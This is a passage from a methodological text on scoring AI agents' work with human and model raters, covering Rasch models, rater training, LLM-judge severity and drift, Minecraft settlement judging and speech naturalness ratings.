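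Scoring one criterion at a time limits the halo effect. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation between criteria, after controlling for essay quality and rater severity, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores each step of an agent's work, uses a cheaper method. Its model judge scores four qualities in one response, and its instructions include a warning that all four rarely deserve the same score. Such a warning could also push scores apart when an agent did equally well on everything.

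### The many-facet Rasch model

If different raters score different towers, simple averages mix the quality of the towers with the severity of the raters. The many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre set out in 1989, estimates the two separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives it in this form:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

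Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives level k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level below. The right side combines the performance's quality (θ), the criterion's difficulty (δ), the rater's severity (λ) and the threshold for moving up to level k (τₖ). The result is in logits, where 0 means the two levels are equally likely, 1 means the higher level is about 2.7 times as likely, and −1 means the reverse.

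Take two equally good towers, each with a quality of 1, and a criterion with a difficulty of 0. The thresholds for levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Rater C, with a severity of 1, scores the first tower, and rater D, with a severity of −1, scores the second. For the choice between a 3 and a 4, the log-odds are:

- Rater C: 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, so a 3 is 2.7 times as likely as a 4.
- Rater D: 1 − 0 − (−1) − 1 = 1, so a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3.

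The same sum for every pair of neighbouring levels gives the full set of probabilities:

| Level | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 21% | 1% |
| 3 | 56% | 21% |
| 4 | 21% | 57% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% |

The most likely outcome is a 3 from C and a 4 from D, although the towers are equally good. In practice, the researcher has only the scores, and uses software to find the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that fit them best. The software would estimate that the two towers are close in quality and attribute most of the difference in scores to the raters.

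This works only if the raters' workloads overlap. Suppose C scores only one agent's towers and D scores only another's. Adding 2 to C's severity and 2 to the quality of every tower C scored would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the scores fit a harsh rater judging good towers just as well as a fair rater judging poor ones.

The model also estimates the distances between levels instead of assuming they are equal. But it does assume that a rater is equally severe on every tower and criterion and, in this version, that all raters share the same thresholds. A rater with strong central tendency breaks the second assumption, which tends to show in the residuals, the gaps between the scores the rater gave and the scores the model predicted.

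### People and language models on the same scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the model to compare human raters with nine language models. People had rated a collection of social media comments by answering ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible answers, and the language models answered the same questions. The table gives agreement on 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

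| Question | Alpha, people | Alpha, models | Weighted kappa, models against the median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.920 |
| Sentiment | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| Insult | 0.724 | 0.842 | 0.874 |
| Attack or defence | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.818 |
| Call for violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.872 |
| Hate speech | 0.662 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Call for mass killing | 0.640 | 0.547 | 0.791 |
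| Humiliation | 0.635 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.553 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Inferior status | 0.542 | 0.734 | 0.815 |

People agreed most on whether a comment was respectful and least on whether it presented a group as inferior. The models agreed with each other more than people did on nine of the ten questions. But on whether a comment was hate speech, the models had one of their highest levels of agreement with each other (alpha) and their lowest with people (kappa), so they shared a standard that differed from the human one.

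All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they were quicker to call a comment hateful. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had one of −1.27, so for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe.

A rater may be harsher on some subjects than others, which a single severity figure doesn't show. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each model's severity changed with the group that a comment was about, and found a significant change in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Chance would produce only about 13, even at a 10% significance level. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful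 than predicted. Similarly, if a rater scores stone watchtowers fairly and wooden ones harshly, correcting for the rater's average severity would overrate the stone towers and still underrate the wooden ones.

The order of the questions also affected the models' answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the question about mass killing first instead of near the end, most models became less likely to call anything hateful. The change was significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

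They also found that some answer levels did not work as separate steps. On a working scale, each step up has a higher threshold than the last, but the models' thresholds were out of order for the questions on violence, mass killing and dehumanisation. Some middle answers were therefore not the most likely choice at any degree of hatefulness. Alpha for the violence question was still 0.758, which shows that raters can agree well while using a five-level scale as if it had two or three levels.

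### How frame-of-reference training works

Organisations have trained raters for decades, mostly to assess employees. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training. Rater error training warns raters about faults such as halo and leniency. Performance dimension training teaches them the criteria, behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and record what happens, and frame-of-reference training gives them a common standard for each level. Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 because error training had produced inconsistent results, which suggests that warning raters about halo may not be enough.

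Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a session of about 45 minutes:

1. The trainer reads the definition of each criterion and its anchors aloud while the raters follow on their forms.
2. The trainer describes behaviour that illustrates different levels of each criterion.
3. The raters watch a practice video of someone who does well on some criteria and badly on others, and score it.
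4. They write their scores on a whiteboard and discuss the differences.
5. The trainer reveals the target score for each criterion and explains why it is right.

The mixed performance in step 3 shows whether raters let their impression of one quality affect their scores for others, which is called the halo effect. For the watchtowers, a good practice case would be a beautiful tower with sound walls but no way up.

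Gorman and colleagues pooled four studies in which 302 students received this training and 169 in a control group watched a general video about assessing performance. Everyone then scored two managers, one weak and one strong, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference between the two managers accounted for 54.6% of the variance in scores in the trained group, compared with 33.5% in the control group. Much of the remaining variance came from individual raters' views and random error, and training reduced both.

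The training changed scores mainly for the weak manager, whom trained raters marked lower on three of the five criteria and overall, but higher on the other two. Gorman and colleagues conclude that the training is most effective at helping people identify poor performance. Their averages support this only in part. Across the five criteria, a panel of three experienced assessors and the control group both gave the weak manager an average of 2.86, while the trained group gave 2.76. On individual criteria, the trained group's averages were a little closer to the panel's than the control group's were for the weak manager (0.21 points away, against 0.30), but a little further away for the strong one (0.15 against 0.12).

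Training improved agreement more clearly. For the weak manager, the standard deviation between raters, averaged over the criteria, was 0.81 with training and 0.97 without. For the strong manager, it was 0.59 with training and 0.83 without. A typical trained rater was therefore closer to the panel, mostly because fewer raters had unusual standards. The comparison used only two videos, and the control group had no practice, so practice alone may explain some of the difference.

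*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), which covered more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review, also found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though some kinds more than others. Differential accuracy, which is how well a rater's scores on each criterion follow the real differences between the people rated, was among the kinds that improved most. Evaluations meant to compare agents need this kind of accuracy.

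### Agreement among trained raters

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether image generators get facts right, used many of the same steps. Its raters scored pictures from 1 to 5 for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, with a written anchor for every level. They first studied the criteria, example pictures and common borderline cases. After a pilot round, they discussed their disagreements and refined the rules for borderline cases. Only those who then passed a test against reference scores could take part.

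Three raters scored each picture without seeing one another's scores. They were unanimous on 57.0% of the scores, one level apart on another 30.2%, and two or more levels apart on the remaining 12.8%. These figures imply that two raters matched exactly 67% to 71% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.717, which is enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. Raters A and B matched on 55% of the varied watchtowers but had an alpha of 0.85, partly because they were never more than one level apart.

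Yu and colleagues were right to calculate these figures before anyone reviewed the large disagreements, because agreement calculated after a review has settled the disputes mostly reflects the review.

The three raters' form displayed a model judge's findings on whether the picture was factually correct. The raters may have agreed partly because they all read these findings, particularly on overall satisfaction, which takes factual errors into account. There was also no untrained group, so the alpha measures agreement within a carefully prepared panel but can't establish how much the preparation contributed to it.

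### Experts and lay raters

An expert rater may know the subject, the rubric or both. A short course can teach an untrained person the rubric, but not how to recognise a factual error in a summary of an article they have barely read.

Measured agreement between language models and people can depend on which people are included. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had scored from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Language models scored the same summaries, and separate Rasch models estimated each summary's quality from the people's scores and from the language models' scores. For the seven larger language models, the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.41 with all eight people included and 0.69 with only the experts.

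The crowd workers evidently blurred or changed the experts' ranking, and they had more influence on the result because they cast five votes to the experts' three. The experts weren't necessarily right, since they and the models could share a taste that ordinary readers lack. But reporting a single average for both groups hides a difference of this size.

The right raters depend on the criterion. Experienced players are likely to notice weaknesses that a newcomer misses when judging whether a tower would survive an attack. But if the criterion is whether ordinary players find the sentry convincing, ordinary players should rate it, because an acting coach's score would measure something else. In both cases the raters need training on the rubric's levels.

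### Model judges as raters

Researchers often choose a model judge by how well its scores correlate with human ones, but correlation can miss large differences in severity. In Sunkavalli's results, twelve language models marked 977 of the Brazilian essays, and their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a gap of 219 points out of 1,000. On the English tasks, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. A gap between extremes grows with the number of raters, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the models.

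Such differences affect which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Adjusting the model's average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% of the essays that should have failed by their human scores.

Model judges also drift, with scores shifting suddenly when a provider releases a new version. Essay scores fell by an average of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A team that changed judges halfway through a study could mistake this for a decline in the work. Sunkavalli found that having both versions score the same 20 essays would be very likely to detect four of the five version changes in the study, while detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. None of the twelve models is among today's leading ones, so these effects may now be larger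 or smaller, but the check is small enough to run on any judge.

Asking the same judge several times averages out random variation but doesn't correct the judge's severity. In the five-judge panel in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so a second run added less than a different judge would have.

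### Comparing a model with an average of people

Wu and colleagues tested their ClawTrack judge model against three professionals, who practised on five steps of agents' work and then independently scored 50 other steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.874 among the professionals and 0.851 between the model and their average score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an individual person, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the model was compared with an average rather than with individual raters.

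The main problem is that a person's scores tend to correlate more strongly with the average of several people's scores than with any one person's. Suppose three people's scores each equal the true quality plus some independent error, and any two people's scores correlate at 0.70. An equally accurate fourth person will correlate at 0.70 with each of them but at 0.78 with their average, because averaging cancels some of their errors. If ClawTrack's 0.874 behaved like a correlation, a fourth professional would reach about 0.91 against the average. The model's 0.851 would then be clearly below human level rather than just short of it.

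That estimate is rough, because kappa is not a correlation and the paper doesn't state which form it used. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, so the figure for three people must be an average over pairs or a related coefficient. The weighting is also unknown, and it can change kappa greatly, as the 20 watchtowers showed. Kappa also needs fixed categories. The people chose from six values between 0 and 1, but an average of three scores often falls between those values, and the judge's published scores include some, such as 0.3 and 0.9, that the people could not give. Someone had to round these scores, which affects the result.

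A fair test would leave out each person in turn and compare both that person and the model with the average of the other two. Because there are only 50 steps, the result should include a confidence interval.

### Why agreement among models is not validity

Model judges can share a bias, since language models learn from much of the same text, often through similar methods. When Wu and colleagues had four models grade the same work, the two from the Gemini family agreed most closely, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with an average of 0.81 across all pairs. The researchers take the generally high agreement as evidence that the scores reflect the rubric rather than the judges' own biases, but biases shared by all four models would also produce high agreement.

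Reliability and validity can diverge widely, as the summary scores show. Cong and colleagues tested 17 fairly small models, which separated good summaries from bad ones with a reliability of 0.948, compared with 0.859 for the eight people. Yet the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. The models' reliability was higher mostly because there were more of them. By the usual formula for averaging raters, 17 people like those eight would reach about 0.93.

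In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, the judges similarly agreed closely with each other (alpha of 0.91) but weakly with people. On a separate set of emotional support conversations, their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings, or 0.15 by Kendall's tau, which handles tied scores better. The human ratings may partly explain this, because supporters were rating their own relevance from 1 to 5 rather than scoring on the same rubric, and their ratings clustered near the top. Neither the weak correlation nor the judges' agreement with each other shows whether the judges scored accurately.

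Some teams use model judges for most of the scoring and send people only the cases on which the models disagree. This saves effort if models and people find the same cases hard. Cong and colleagues tested that by measuring how far each group's scores strayed from what its Rasch model predicted. For the same summary and criterion, the two groups' deviations correlated at only 0.15. The model judges' scores strayed most on factual consistency with the source, while people's scores strayed most on coherence. A team that sent people only the cases on which the models disagree would therefore send them many factual checks and few of the coherence judgments that people find hard. It should also send them a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, since only that would reveal mistakes the models share.

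## Scoring the quality of what an agent builds

People have scored program-built Minecraft settlements since 2018, when the Generative Design in Minecraft competition held its first round. Entrants submit a program that must build a settlement on an unseen map, so there is no blueprint to compare the result with. The first entries were hand-written algorithms rather than language-model agents, but judging them was hard for the same reason as scoring the watchtower, because many different buildings would count as good.

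### Eleven levels and five descriptions

*The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports on the competition's first round. Four programs each built settlements on three maps: fairly level ground split by a river, a dense jungle, and a mountainous island. Judges scored four criteria. Adaptability is how well the settlement suits its terrain, and functionality is what it offers players and villagers, such as food, protection and passable routes. Narrative is whether the place suggests a story about the people who built it, and aesthetics is how it looks. Each criterion came with example questions, which the organisers told judges to treat as illustrations rather than a checklist.

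The scale ran from 0 to 10, with these anchors:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | No consideration of the criterion at all |
| 1–4 | Some aspects address the criterion |
| 5 | Comparable to the work of a naive human |
| 6–9 | Expert human work over a longer time, possibly by a group |
| 10 | Superhuman, surprising even from a dedicated group of experts |

Salge and colleagues knew that the literature advised fewer levels. They wanted one scale to cover work below, at and above human standard, and they hoped that rising averages would show progress from year to year. But eleven levels share only five descriptions here. A judge who places a settlement somewhere between 1 and 4 gets no help in choosing among those four scores, and the first year's averages fell mostly in that band:

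| Entry | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.42 | 4.71 | 3.17 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 3.25 | 2.46 | 3.79 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.21 | 2.13 | 3.54 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 2.20 |

Only one of the 16 single-criterion averages is above 5. The organisers left room at the top of the scale for future programs, and the judges had almost no guidance for separating the actual entries. Describing separate levels within the 1–4 band would probably have helped more than including a 10.

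The narrative scores suggest that judges didn't apply the lowest anchor literally either. They generally thought that no entry had really addressed narrative, which sounds like a 0, yet every entry averaged more than 2. Some judges may have given credit for stories that the programmers hadn't planned. For example, the tightly packed, undecorated houses of entry 4 made its city feel poor, although its author had designed no narrative. The criterion allows this because it covers what a settlement evokes rather than what its author intended.

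### Agreement on a clear winner

Salge and colleagues sent the settlements to 17 people, and eight returned scores in time. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.51, which the organisers call decent. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly each judge scored, so one judge's 3 could have been another's 5. Because the figure covers the whole competition, it also doesn't show whether judges agreed as well about narrative as about functionality.

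Seven of the eight judges ranked entry 1 first overall. If each had picked one of the four entries at random, that much agreement on any one entry would occur about once in 650 competitions, so the result is good evidence that entry 1 was ahead. It is much weaker evidence about the order of the other three, which were within 0.9 points of each other, while entry 1 led by 1.3 points. Most of that lead came from adaptability and functionality. On aesthetics, entry 1 was only 0.42 points ahead of entry 4, so a panel that cared mainly about looks might have agreed less.

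The result also depends on only a few builds. The organisers ran each program once per map because the judges' time was limited, but some programs used random numbers and would have built something different on a second run. An unusually good or bad settlement could therefore have changed an entry's score even if the judges agreed.

Salge and colleagues say that validity is harder to establish than agreement, and they argue that the scores should relate to the topics in the example questions. That is reasonable, but the criteria overlap. Two of the maps had a river, and no entry built a bridge. They note that bridges would have helped both functionality and adaptability, so averaging the four criteria can penalise one missing bridge twice. To count each fault only once, the rubric has to assign it to one criterion, as the notes for the watchtower anchors do.

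### The judge whose favourite did not win

In 2021, one judge scored every settlement by the guide, then mentioned on the competition's chat server that their favourite program was not the one with the most points. This prompted Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023), in *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, to look for qualities that the four criteria might miss. They analysed the optional written comments from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 competitions, in which 17 judges had assessed 21 entries. They labelled the points that judges raised, agreed on the labels for each year, and grouped them into eight main themes and seven sub-themes.

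Many themes in the judges' comments fit the official criteria, including finding their way around, food and protection from monsters, and whether buildings suited the landscape. Judges also praised variety, which was not a criterion, although one example question for aesthetics asks about an appropriate level of variation. But they wanted a settlement's houses to look as if they belonged together. Hervé and colleagues could not work out where variety should stop and consistency begin, because judges disagreed about what was a matter of quality and what was a choice of style.

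Another theme was how a settlement affected the judge. Windmills, towers and skyscrapers produced something close to awe, and one judge dug up some mossy stones that looked like ruins to see whether anything lay beneath them. The four criteria don't obviously account for buildings that draw judges into exploring. A single fault, such as a house hanging off a cliff on a huge foundation, could also spoil an otherwise convincing settlement.

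A missing criterion could explain the judge's remark, but so could weighting. Suppose a judge gives one settlement 6, 6, 4 and 4 on the four criteria and another 4, 3, 5 and 7. The first wins with an average of 5.0 to 4.75. A judge who cares most about aesthetics can still prefer the second, even if the criteria cover everything that matters to them. One chat message isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, or to tell how often a judge's favourite differs from the settlement they gave the highest total.

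If raters strictly follow an incomplete rubric, their scores leave out something they value. Otherwise, they may raise the score for aesthetics or narrative to reward a settlement they love, and then nobody can tell what those scores mean. Asking separately "How good is this overall?" lets raters record that preference without changing the other scores. If overall scores often disagree with the criteria scores, the raters' comments can suggest what to add to the rubric. The designer may still decide to leave it out, since a client who needs a usable watchtower might not care about awe. The report should then say that the scores measure usefulness and not how much people liked the building.

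### Whether a 4 in one year equals a 4 in another

The judges' comments suggest that the competition's scores may not be comparable across years, even though the scale is anchored to "a naive human", who should build about as well in 2020 as in 2018. According to Hervé and colleagues, changing building materials to match the local landscape seemed innovative in the first year and boring by the fourth. A program that did only this could therefore have scored lower in a later year without being any worse. The same bias would make average scores understate the field's progress.

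Judges also disagreed about which standard to apply. Some wrote that a settlement was great for something an algorithm had made, while others compared it harshly with human work, even though the anchors explicitly refer to human work. If the mix of these judges changes, the average score changes too. The panel had nine, eleven and nine judges in the three years by the study's count, though the competition's own report gives eight for the first. New maps also make scores harder to compare, since a jungle is harder to build in than a plain.

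As with drift within a session, the organisers could check whether scores are comparable between years by including old work, running an earlier program on the new maps without telling the judges. If the 2018 winner had then averaged 3.4 instead of 4.38, the difference would estimate the combined effect of changes in the judges' standards and the maps. Without a check like this, score changes between years are unreliable, though rankings within a year are fairly safe.

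### What 91.5% alignment means in MCU

Agent benchmarks often replace the panel with a model judge. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates agents on thousands of Minecraft tasks, some of which involve building. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then scores the attempt from a video sampled at one frame in every 30. It rates the attempt under each heading at one of five levels, from "very poor" to "excellent", recorded as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

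The reported 91.5% alignment with human ratings is based on whether the model's scores favoured the same video as people did, not on whether the scores matched. Twenty expert players watched pairs of videos of the same task and chose between "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". Zheng and colleagues kept only the 236 pairs with a clear winner. The figure is an F1 score, which balances winners the model missed against winners it wrongly named, averaged over the six headings. Discarding the ties and double failures removed the pairs that people found hardest to separate, and such pairs may be common when two agents are about equally good.

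Results also depended on the judge model. For building tasks, F1 was 85 with GPT-4o but 62 and 43 with two open models.

In a separate test, closer to rubric scoring, people gave 227 ratings to individual videos, and the researchers correlated these with the model's scores. Pearson's correlation between the model and people was 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, slightly below the 0.83 and 0.69 between people. Creativity had the lowest correlation of the six headings but a perfect F1 of 100 in the paired test. Perhaps few pairs differed clearly in creativity, and those that did were easy to judge.

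Zheng and colleagues' six headings cover how well an agent carries out a building task, which is useful for finding out why it fails, but none covers the quality of the finished building. An agent could make steady progress, waste no blocks and correct its mistakes and still build an ugly tower, so a client who sees only the result would need different criteria.

### Looks without likeness in LMBuild

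*LMBuild* scores the finished object separately for aesthetics and for likeness to a reference. For aesthetics, two vision-language models rate plain renderings from 1 to 10 on proportion, coherence and refinement. For likeness, the models are also given a picture of the target and rate whether the main components are present, in the right place, at the right scale and recognisable in detail. A program's measurements of shape and symmetry make up a quarter of the likeness score.

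Separate scores for aesthetics and likeness can differ widely. One version of Cube3D, which generates objects from text without using the reference picture, had the highest aesthetics score of the 30 systems, 82.2 out of 100, but scored only 57.7 for likeness.

The model judges' raw scores bunched together, so the researchers calibrated them on 48 designs that people had rated from 1 to 5. They shifted and stretched the model scores to match the average and spread of the human ratings. For aesthetics, a raw average of about 4.4 became 0 and one of about 7.5 became 100, so roughly a third of the judges' scale covered the whole range of human opinion. This corrects leniency and central tendency, but not a judge's preference for the wrong design, because shifting and stretching the scores leaves the designs in the same order.

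The test of the calibrated scores used another 42 designs, made by six systems for seven objects. For aesthetics, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.83 across the systems' averages but 0.60 across individual designs. The higher correlation is based on only six averages, and the judges still made a notable ranking error. People ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 85.7, while the judges ranked it third, with 72.0, behind PartPacker, a specialised generator that people scored at only 60.7. The judges' score for a system differed from the human score by an average of 14.8 points, or about 0.6 of a level on the 1-to-5 scale.

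The judges' rank correlation of 0.60 for aesthetics is higher than the 0.52 between two people, but as with ClawTrack, the comparison favors the model if its ratings were checked against an average of people's ratings. The published figures suggest that two of the four volunteers rated each design. If so, another equally good rater would have a correlation of about 0.60 with their average for aesthetics and 0.78 for likeness. The judges reached 0.64 for likeness, so by this rough estimate they were about as good as one more volunteer at judging aesthetics and clearly worse at judging likeness.

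The sample gives less support for the idea that people judge the two qualities separately. The volunteers ranked the six systems in the same order on both criteria, except for swapping first and second place. Good systems may do well at both, or the volunteers may have let likeness influence how they rated looks. A test that included attractive objects unlike the reference and faithful copies of ugly references would distinguish between these explanations.

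### How far professional designers agree

Agreement about looks might be low in these studies because few of the raters were designers. For *AUV-BENCH*, a benchmark of web page design, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 professional designers with at least three years' experience. They rated 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, with three designers rating each page. Each designer first studied 40 example pages, one for each level of each criterion, which is about as thorough a set of anchors as a rubric is likely to have.

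After the researchers removed seven designers who had given every page a 1 or every page a 5, ordinal alpha still ranged from 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout, well below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667. The filter would not have removed a designer who gave every page a 3.

Expertise and examples evidently don't guarantee agreement, but aesthetic ratings can reach an alpha above 0.43. The people who rated picture sequences for *LogiStory* had an alpha of 0.60 for aesthetic appeal. Alpha is lower when items are similar, and web pages that real companies have published may vary less in quality than the output of image generators, some of which is plainly broken. Different designers also rated different pages, so differences in how harshly they scored lowered alpha too.

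The table lists the main results. It uses different coefficients from row to row, so a larger number doesn't prove better agreement.

| Study | What people rated | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salge and colleagues | Settlements, four criteria, 0–10 | Pearson 0.51 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Videos, task progress, five levels | Pearson 0.83 | Pearson 0.78 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Videos, creativity, five levels | Pearson 0.69 | Pearson 0.63 |
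| *LMBuild* | Objects, aesthetics, 1–5 | Spearman 0.52 | Spearman 0.60 |
| *LMBuild* | Objects, likeness, 1–5 | Spearman 0.73 | Spearman 0.64 |
| Deng and colleagues | Web pages, eight criteria, 1–5 | Alpha 0.33–0.43 | Spearman up to 0.57 |

In the two studies that allow a comparison, raters agreed more about progress than about creativity, and more about likeness than about beauty. Raters can check progress and likeness against something outside their own taste. Designers of a watchtower rubric should therefore expect less agreement on looks than on soundness, and plan for more raters to score looks.

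The best model result for web pages, 0.57, should also be read with caution. Qwen3.7-Plus, one of two models to reach it, ranked whole pages moderately well, but its scores were 1.25 levels away from the designers' average. When Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged a page's spacing, typography or other features, the model's overall score stayed the same for 83.5% of pages.

### What raters need to see

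The competition's judges walked through each settlement as a player would. Some faults are hard to find any other way. One settlement had a door that opened straight onto water, and another was split by a river with no way across. The winning program's houses looked lived-in from outside, with windows and lights, but were empty. An aerial picture, the natural way to show a whole settlement, would hide the empty rooms and make the river look like scenery rather than an obstacle.

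Going inside a building can raise scores as well as lower them. One judge was impressed by skyscrapers partly because they had furniture, stairs and light fittings. Hervé and colleagues found that judges assessed interiors more or less separately from exteriors, so raters who see only the exterior miss an entire judgment. They argue that people should interact with a settlement instead of only observing it. However, their evidence is what judges wrote after walking around, and they had no comparison group that saw only pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving half the raters screenshots of 20 towers, having the other half walk through the same towers, and comparing the scores for each criterion.

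Judges can't test everything by walking through a settlement. They used Minecraft's creative mode, in which monsters can't hurt the player, so when they answered the functionality question about protection from danger, they had to infer the answer from walls and lighting. A short attempt to climb the watchtower in survival mode at night would be a better test of it than any number of pictures.

Standard views make comparisons fairer, but they also determine what can affect the score. *LMBuild* uses grey renderings so that colour doesn't distract from form. In Minecraft, grey renderings would hide part of the design, since a stone tower would look identical to one of the same shape built from dirt and wool. For judging how an object divides into parts, *LMBuild* shows two assembled and two exploded views if there are at most 40 parts, but only front and top views if there are more, so adding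 a 41st part changes which views are used for scoring.

Raters need different evidence for different criteria. They need to see every wall and floor to judge soundness, and someone has to try the route to judge access. For looks, they need at least a view from the distance and height at which players will normally see the tower. Adaptability also requires a picture of the site before work began, because otherwise a rater can't tell whether the agent fitted the tower to a flat hilltop or levelled the hill to make one. A video from the agent's own viewpoint, as in MCU, may never show the back of the building.

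The rubric should tell raters to score an unfinished build as it stands and to record separately how much of the task the agent completed. Otherwise, if an agent runs out of time with four handsome half-height walls, one rater may score the walls and another the tower they imagine. MCU's progress score measures completion, giving partial credit to agents that rarely finish.

Benchmarks differ in how they score an agent that produces nothing. *LMBuild* gives a failed attempt 0 out of 100. A human rating of 1 out of 5 also converts to 0 on that scale, so a missing object can score the same as a very ugly one. Deng and colleagues score model-generated web pages from 1 to 5 and give failures 0. One small model, MiniCPM-V-4.6, averaged 0.53. Since every working page earned at least 1, at least 47% of its pages must have failed, so the average reflects failures more than design quality.

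How unfinished towers are counted can change which agent scores higher. If an agent finishes eight towers out of ten and each gets a 4 for appearance, its average is 4.0 over the finished towers, 3.4 if the missing ones count as 1, and 3.2 if they count as 0. An agent that finishes all ten with an average of 3.5 scores lower by the first method and higher by the other two. Publishing the completion rate beside the average for finished towers lets readers judge reliability and appearance separately.

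## Scoring how natural an agent's performance looks

Once the watchtower is built, the agent has to play its sentry. Raters usually score how "natural" the acting looks, but the word has several meanings, and raters who have different ones in mind will disagree even if they notice the same things.

### Four meanings of "natural"

At step five of the scene, the merchant offers the sentry a bribe. Suppose the agent's role sheet describes a proud old soldier of few words, and the agent replies aloud, "Oh, um, no, mate, I can't, I can't take that, sorry." A rater could score this line on four different criteria:

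| Meaning | Question for the rater | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a human | Could a person have said this, in this way? | 5 | The stumbling sounds like a real, flustered person |
| Fluent | Does the speech run smoothly? | 2 | The sentry hesitates and restarts |
| Fitting the situation | Is this a plausible reaction to a bribe? | 4 | The refusal makes sense, though the apology is odd |
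| True to the character | Would this particular sentry react like this? | 2 | A proud soldier would not stammer or say sorry |

If the rubric has only one criterion, "naturalness", one rater can give the line a 5 and another a 2, and both can defend their scores. Improving one quality can also damage another. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that talking AI systems sounded artificial partly because they avoided fillers such as "um", hedges such as "probably" and breathing sounds. Removing the sentry's hesitations would make the line more fluent but less human.

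Speech researchers have the same problem. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, call naturalness "underspecified" and note that papers often use the term even when listeners answered a differently worded question. Listeners' instructions also vary. In *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), listeners imagine a native speaker and ignore mispronunciations. In *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025), they ignore emotion and prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech), and rate on a separate scale whether the voice acting suits the context. Both instructions make the question clearer, but under the second, a sentry who refused the bribe in a monotone could still get a 5 for naturalness.

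### The mean opinion score

The usual measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate each recording as 1 (bad), 2 (poor), 3 (fair), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent), and the MOS is the average of their ratings. These labels come from P.800, an International Telecommunication Union recommendation for judging transmission quality. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise researchers to cite P.800 only if they ask listeners about quality, and to cite the protocol of the Blizzard Challenge, a speech-synthesis competition, if they ask about naturalness.

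The anchors are single adjectives, and nothing shows the listener what "fair" sounds like. Listeners seem to infer it from the other recordings in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much those other recordings matter. They started from an older test of 187 systems, which covered more than a decade of progress and included some recordings of real people. They then ran four new tests with new listeners, keeping roughly the better half of the systems each time, so that the remaining voices were heard alongside increasingly good ones.

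| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall in any system's score | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 |

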